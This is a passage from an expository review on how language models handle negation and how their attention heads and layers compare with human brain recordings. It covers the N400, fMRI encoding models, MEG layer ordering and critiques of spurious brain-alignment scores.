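A language model judged that the attention outputs promoted words related to the negated meaning in over 80% of examples and suppressed words related to the original concept in over 30%. However, an example counted if even one of the top ten words in any of nine layers matched, which gives each example up to 90 chances to match. Applying the same procedure to prompts without "not" would show how many of these matches occur by chance.

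If this account is right, the three methods would probably give different answers even for the same prompt:

- Patching the final token would begin to have an effect around layer 14 and would still have one at the end. Adding up the effects by layer would then assign much of the work to the late layers.
- Merging "not" and "gas" would do damage until the final token had read from them, and little afterwards. This would look like composition spread across the first half of the network.
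- A subspace fitted to the final token would appear around layer 14, near the middle.

The measurements are therefore compatible, but they don't show that late layers do the integrating or that models never form stable units. It is more informative to change the inputs to a computation and its result separately. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these two kinds of intervention, layer by layer, on problems about days of the week and clock times, and identifies a depth at which the model's processing changes phase. The same comparison applied to negation could show at what depth "not" and "gas" stop mattering separately and their combined meaning begins to matter.

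Late layers can also strongly affect an answer without combining meanings. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones. When Zhou and colleagues blocked the final token's attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8%. Some of the blocked heads apparently promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". The 67.8% figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen using the same prompts, but the five other models they tested also improved. In these cases, later attention partly overrides a meaning that earlier layers had combined correctly.

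## Comparing heads and layers with brain recordings

Psychologists studied how people combine word meanings long before language models existed, often by recording electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers now use brain recordings to test whether a model's heads and layers contain the same information as the brain of someone reading or hearing the same text.

### The N400

The N400 is a negative wave that electrodes on the scalp pick up when a person reads a word. It begins about 250 milliseconds after the word appears and peaks at around 400. According to *Category Mistakes Electrified*, most words in a sentence produce an N400, but it is larger when a word does not fit its context. Kutas and Hillyard, who discovered the wave, found a larger N400 when "He spread the warm bread with" ended in "socks" than when it ended in "butter".

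One word can produce a larger N400 than another even when both make sense in the sentence. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* describes a larger N400 at "dog" in "Don't touch the wet dog" than at "paint" in "Don't touch the wet paint". In another experiment it describes, the context came from earlier sentences. Jane was supposed to wake her brother at five in the morning, but he had already got dressed. After this story, "Jane told the brother that he was exceptionally slow" produced a larger N400 than the same sentence with "quick".

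The N400 may reflect how hard it is to integrate a word's meaning into the context, or how hard it is to retrieve that meaning from memory, which a helpful context makes easier. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* favours the retrieval view and links integration to a later wave, the P600. In its experiment, even expected words produced a slightly larger N400 if they were unrelated to the words before them.

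A brain response that depends on context therefore does not prove that the brain is combining meanings at that moment. The same caution applies to a model's layers.

### How an encoding model works

N400 experiments compare sentences written specially for them, but an encoding model can use ordinary stories because a language model supplies a vector for each word in context. Neuroscientists use these vectors to find brain regions that respond to context. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) instead used brain recordings to evaluate a model's layers.

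*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The scanner recorded the whole brain every two seconds, and the researchers averaged the signal within each of 416 regions.

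They then gave the text to a multilingual version of BERT and saved each word's vector at each layer. Blood oxygen changes several seconds after brain activity does, so they spread each vector over the following scans to match the usual delay. For each region, a regression learned 768 weights, one for each coordinate of the vector:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad \text{brain score} = \text{corr}(X_{\text{test}}\hat{W},\, Y_{\text{test}})$$

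Here $X$ has one row of model activations for each scan, $Y$ is the region's response, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, which reduces how much noise the regression fits. The recording had nine parts of about ten minutes each. The researchers fit the regression on eight parts and tested its predictions on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part.

Brain scores are usually small because fMRI is noisy. In the large-scale brain network that BERT predicted best, the average correlation was at most 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation. Many studies therefore report scores as a share of a noise ceiling, an estimate of how much any model could predict. Like a probe, an encoding model shows that activations contain information, but not how the language model or the brain uses it.

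### Predicting brain activity from attention

Most encoding studies use the residual stream, which mixes a word's own meaning with information that attention has added from other words. Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022), in *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, used only the attention weights of BERT and GPT-2 to predict fMRI responses from six people reading English stories. The weights predicted responses in much of the frontal and temporal cortex, and those from the middle layers did best. They predicted responses better than vectors for individual words in most of these areas, and better than contextual vectors in some.

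The researchers suggest that these brain areas may integrate context. But attention weights don't show what information a head copies. They also depend on how many words the head can attend to, so they carry information about a word's position. The study controlled for low-level sensory features, but those don't necessarily include position.

#### Head outputs and cortical regions

A more detailed study compared the outputs of BERT's 144 heads with fMRI recordings from 63 people, who each listened to about 13 minutes of stories. The researchers controlled for the rate of words and speech sounds and tested their predictions on held-out stretches of each story.

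Together, the head outputs predicted activity in language regions about as well as the residual stream. Both predicted it better than grammatical labels in most of these regions, and the residual stream did better than static word vectors, which ignore context, in several. The best layer for predicting a region averaged 7.2 of 12 for head outputs and 8.9 for the residual stream. Because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers, the peak for head outputs is a better clue to where BERT gathers the context that matters for these predictions.

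To compare heads, the researchers included all of them in one regression and measured each head's weight in each brain region. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation in these weights across language regions. One correlated at 0.65 with how far back a head attends. Heads that attend far back had more weight in prefrontal and left anterior temporal regions, while heads that attend to recent words had more weight in posterior temporal regions.

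When the researchers shuffled the output coordinates among the heads of each layer, the two main patterns accounted for only 17% of the variation, so the grouping into heads is not arbitrary. But all 64 coordinates of a head's output share one attention pattern, so they would have the same look-back distance even if the head did only part of a computation. The regression also tends to divide weight among heads that carry similar information, so a large weight can't show that a particular head is responsible for the match.

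The study also tested whether heads that encode a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, predict brain activity better. They generally did in the angular gyrus and middle frontal gyrus, but the link was almost absent in the medial prefrontal regions. It disappeared in an untrained BERT, so BERT's architecture alone can't explain it.

#### Single heads and the length of context

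In *Interpretability tools reveal what components of NLP models drive similarity*, De Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared attention heads with fMRI recordings of story reading. They used representational similarity analysis, without fitting a regression. This method measures how similar the model's activations are for each pair of moments in the text, does the same for the brain responses, and compares the two sets of similarities.

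Heads in the same layer of GPT-2 or BERT differed greatly in how well they matched brain recordings, and some matched better than their whole layer did. The rest of the layer may still be relevant to the brain. The comparison used no fitted weights, so every coordinate affects the score, and coordinates unrelated to the brain response can lower a layer's score even if the layer contains everything in the head.

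Almost all layers matched the brain better with 8 to 12 words of earlier text than with none, but only middle and higher layers improved further beyond 16 words. Lower layers relied mostly on the words just before the current one. This supports a match between context-dependent activity in the model and in the brain, but a better match with more context doesn't show how either one uses that context.

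### Does depth in the model match order in the brain?

If models and brains combine meanings in the same order, early layers should match early brain responses and later layers should match later ones. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which follows brain activity from moment to moment. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The study used regression to predict a layer's activations from the brain signal at a given time after a word began, the reverse of the usual direction.

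For nine layers of each model, the researchers found the time when this prediction worked best and correlated it with the layer's depth. Averaged over nine models, the correlation was 0.99. It rose with model size in the Pythia family, from 0.44 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the largest. In Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, though the gains slowed considerably after 50 words.

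These results show a consistent order, and the effect of context makes it hard to attribute that order to the meanings of individual words. But a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show how far apart the peaks are. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so the nine layers aren't independent tests.

The order might also arise partly because late layers prepare the prediction of the next word, which the listener hears a moment later. Raugel and colleagues found the same order for the most predictable words (0.92) and the most surprising ones (0.83). However, they grouped words by their own predictability, not that of the following word, so this explanation remains possible.

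Yang and colleagues found no comparable progression across brain regions. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions equally well, although the activations changed steadily with depth. The layer that best predicted a region also varied between languages without a consistent pattern. fMRI may be too slow to reveal an order that MEG can detect, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

FastText, a set of static word vectors, predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better in all three languages. Within BERT, the last layer explained variation that the input vectors missed in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input vectors explained nothing extra in any region. Context therefore added some information, but not a broad advantage. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which may have limited the benefit of context.

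The single layer that best matches brain recordings is often near the middle. In Raugel and colleagues' models it was about 60% of the way through. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that brain alignment peaked at intermediate layers in three models, both when people spoke and when they listened. This agrees with the probe results.

### High scores without language

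Some high brain scores come from a flaw in how researchers divide their data. In an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT2-XL appeared to explain all the predictable variation in one fMRI dataset. Participants read short passages one sentence at a time, and the researchers randomly assigned sentences to the training and test data, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language, so a regression can predict the brain response to a test sentence partly from which passage the sentence belongs to.

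Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, demonstrated this with a model that contains no information about language. The model gives similar vectors to sentences from the same passage and perpendicular vectors to sentences from different passages. With random splits, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, its score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

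The way the data are split can even reverse which layers score highest. On the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, but its intermediate layers did with whole passages held out.

Some problems remain even with correct splits. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, an earlier analysis of the same passages, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) held out whole passages and added predictors one step at a time. The table gives the share of variation in the brain responses that each set of predictors predicted in the dataset's two experiments.

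| Predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the second experiment, position, length and static word vectors predicted more than GPT2-XL did. Everything added after them, including GPT2-XL, contributed only 0.71 and 0.54 percentage points. Position and length also accounted for almost everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict, which undermines the idea that the transformer's design makes it brain-like before any training.

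These criticisms don't apply equally to all brain scores. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase, who has worked on several encoding studies, agrees that random splits are wrong but notes that most of the studies he checked had avoided them. He adds that the reanalysed datasets are small and unusual. Hadidi and colleagues themselves found that contextual models beat static word vectors in all three datasets even with correct splits.

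*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sweeping negative result. To count as aligned, a model had to beat controls such as random vectors and activations shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and pass two further tests. None of 146 comparisons passed. However, only 35 of 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation even before any comparison with controls. About half should have been positive by chance if the activations had contained no useful information. The procedure was therefore predicting poorly, so the negative result is weak evidence about models that predict well elsewhere.

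Jia usefully distinguishes correspondence, a reproducible statistical link, from alignment, which requires evidence of shared organization. Even a high score that holds up under every control for position and timing would establish only correspondence. For example, if a listener's brain and a model both represent "not good" as negative, a regression can link the two whether the model used one head or twenty, and whether or not the brain does anything resembling attention.

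Sentences like the one about Jane's brother would allow a stricter test of context. The final sentence stays the same while the story before it changes, so static word vectors and sentence length can't predict any difference in the brain's response to it. If a head's output predicts that difference in new stories, the output contains relevant context. Removing the head would show whether the model needs it to interpret the sentence, but not whether the brain uses the same mechanism.
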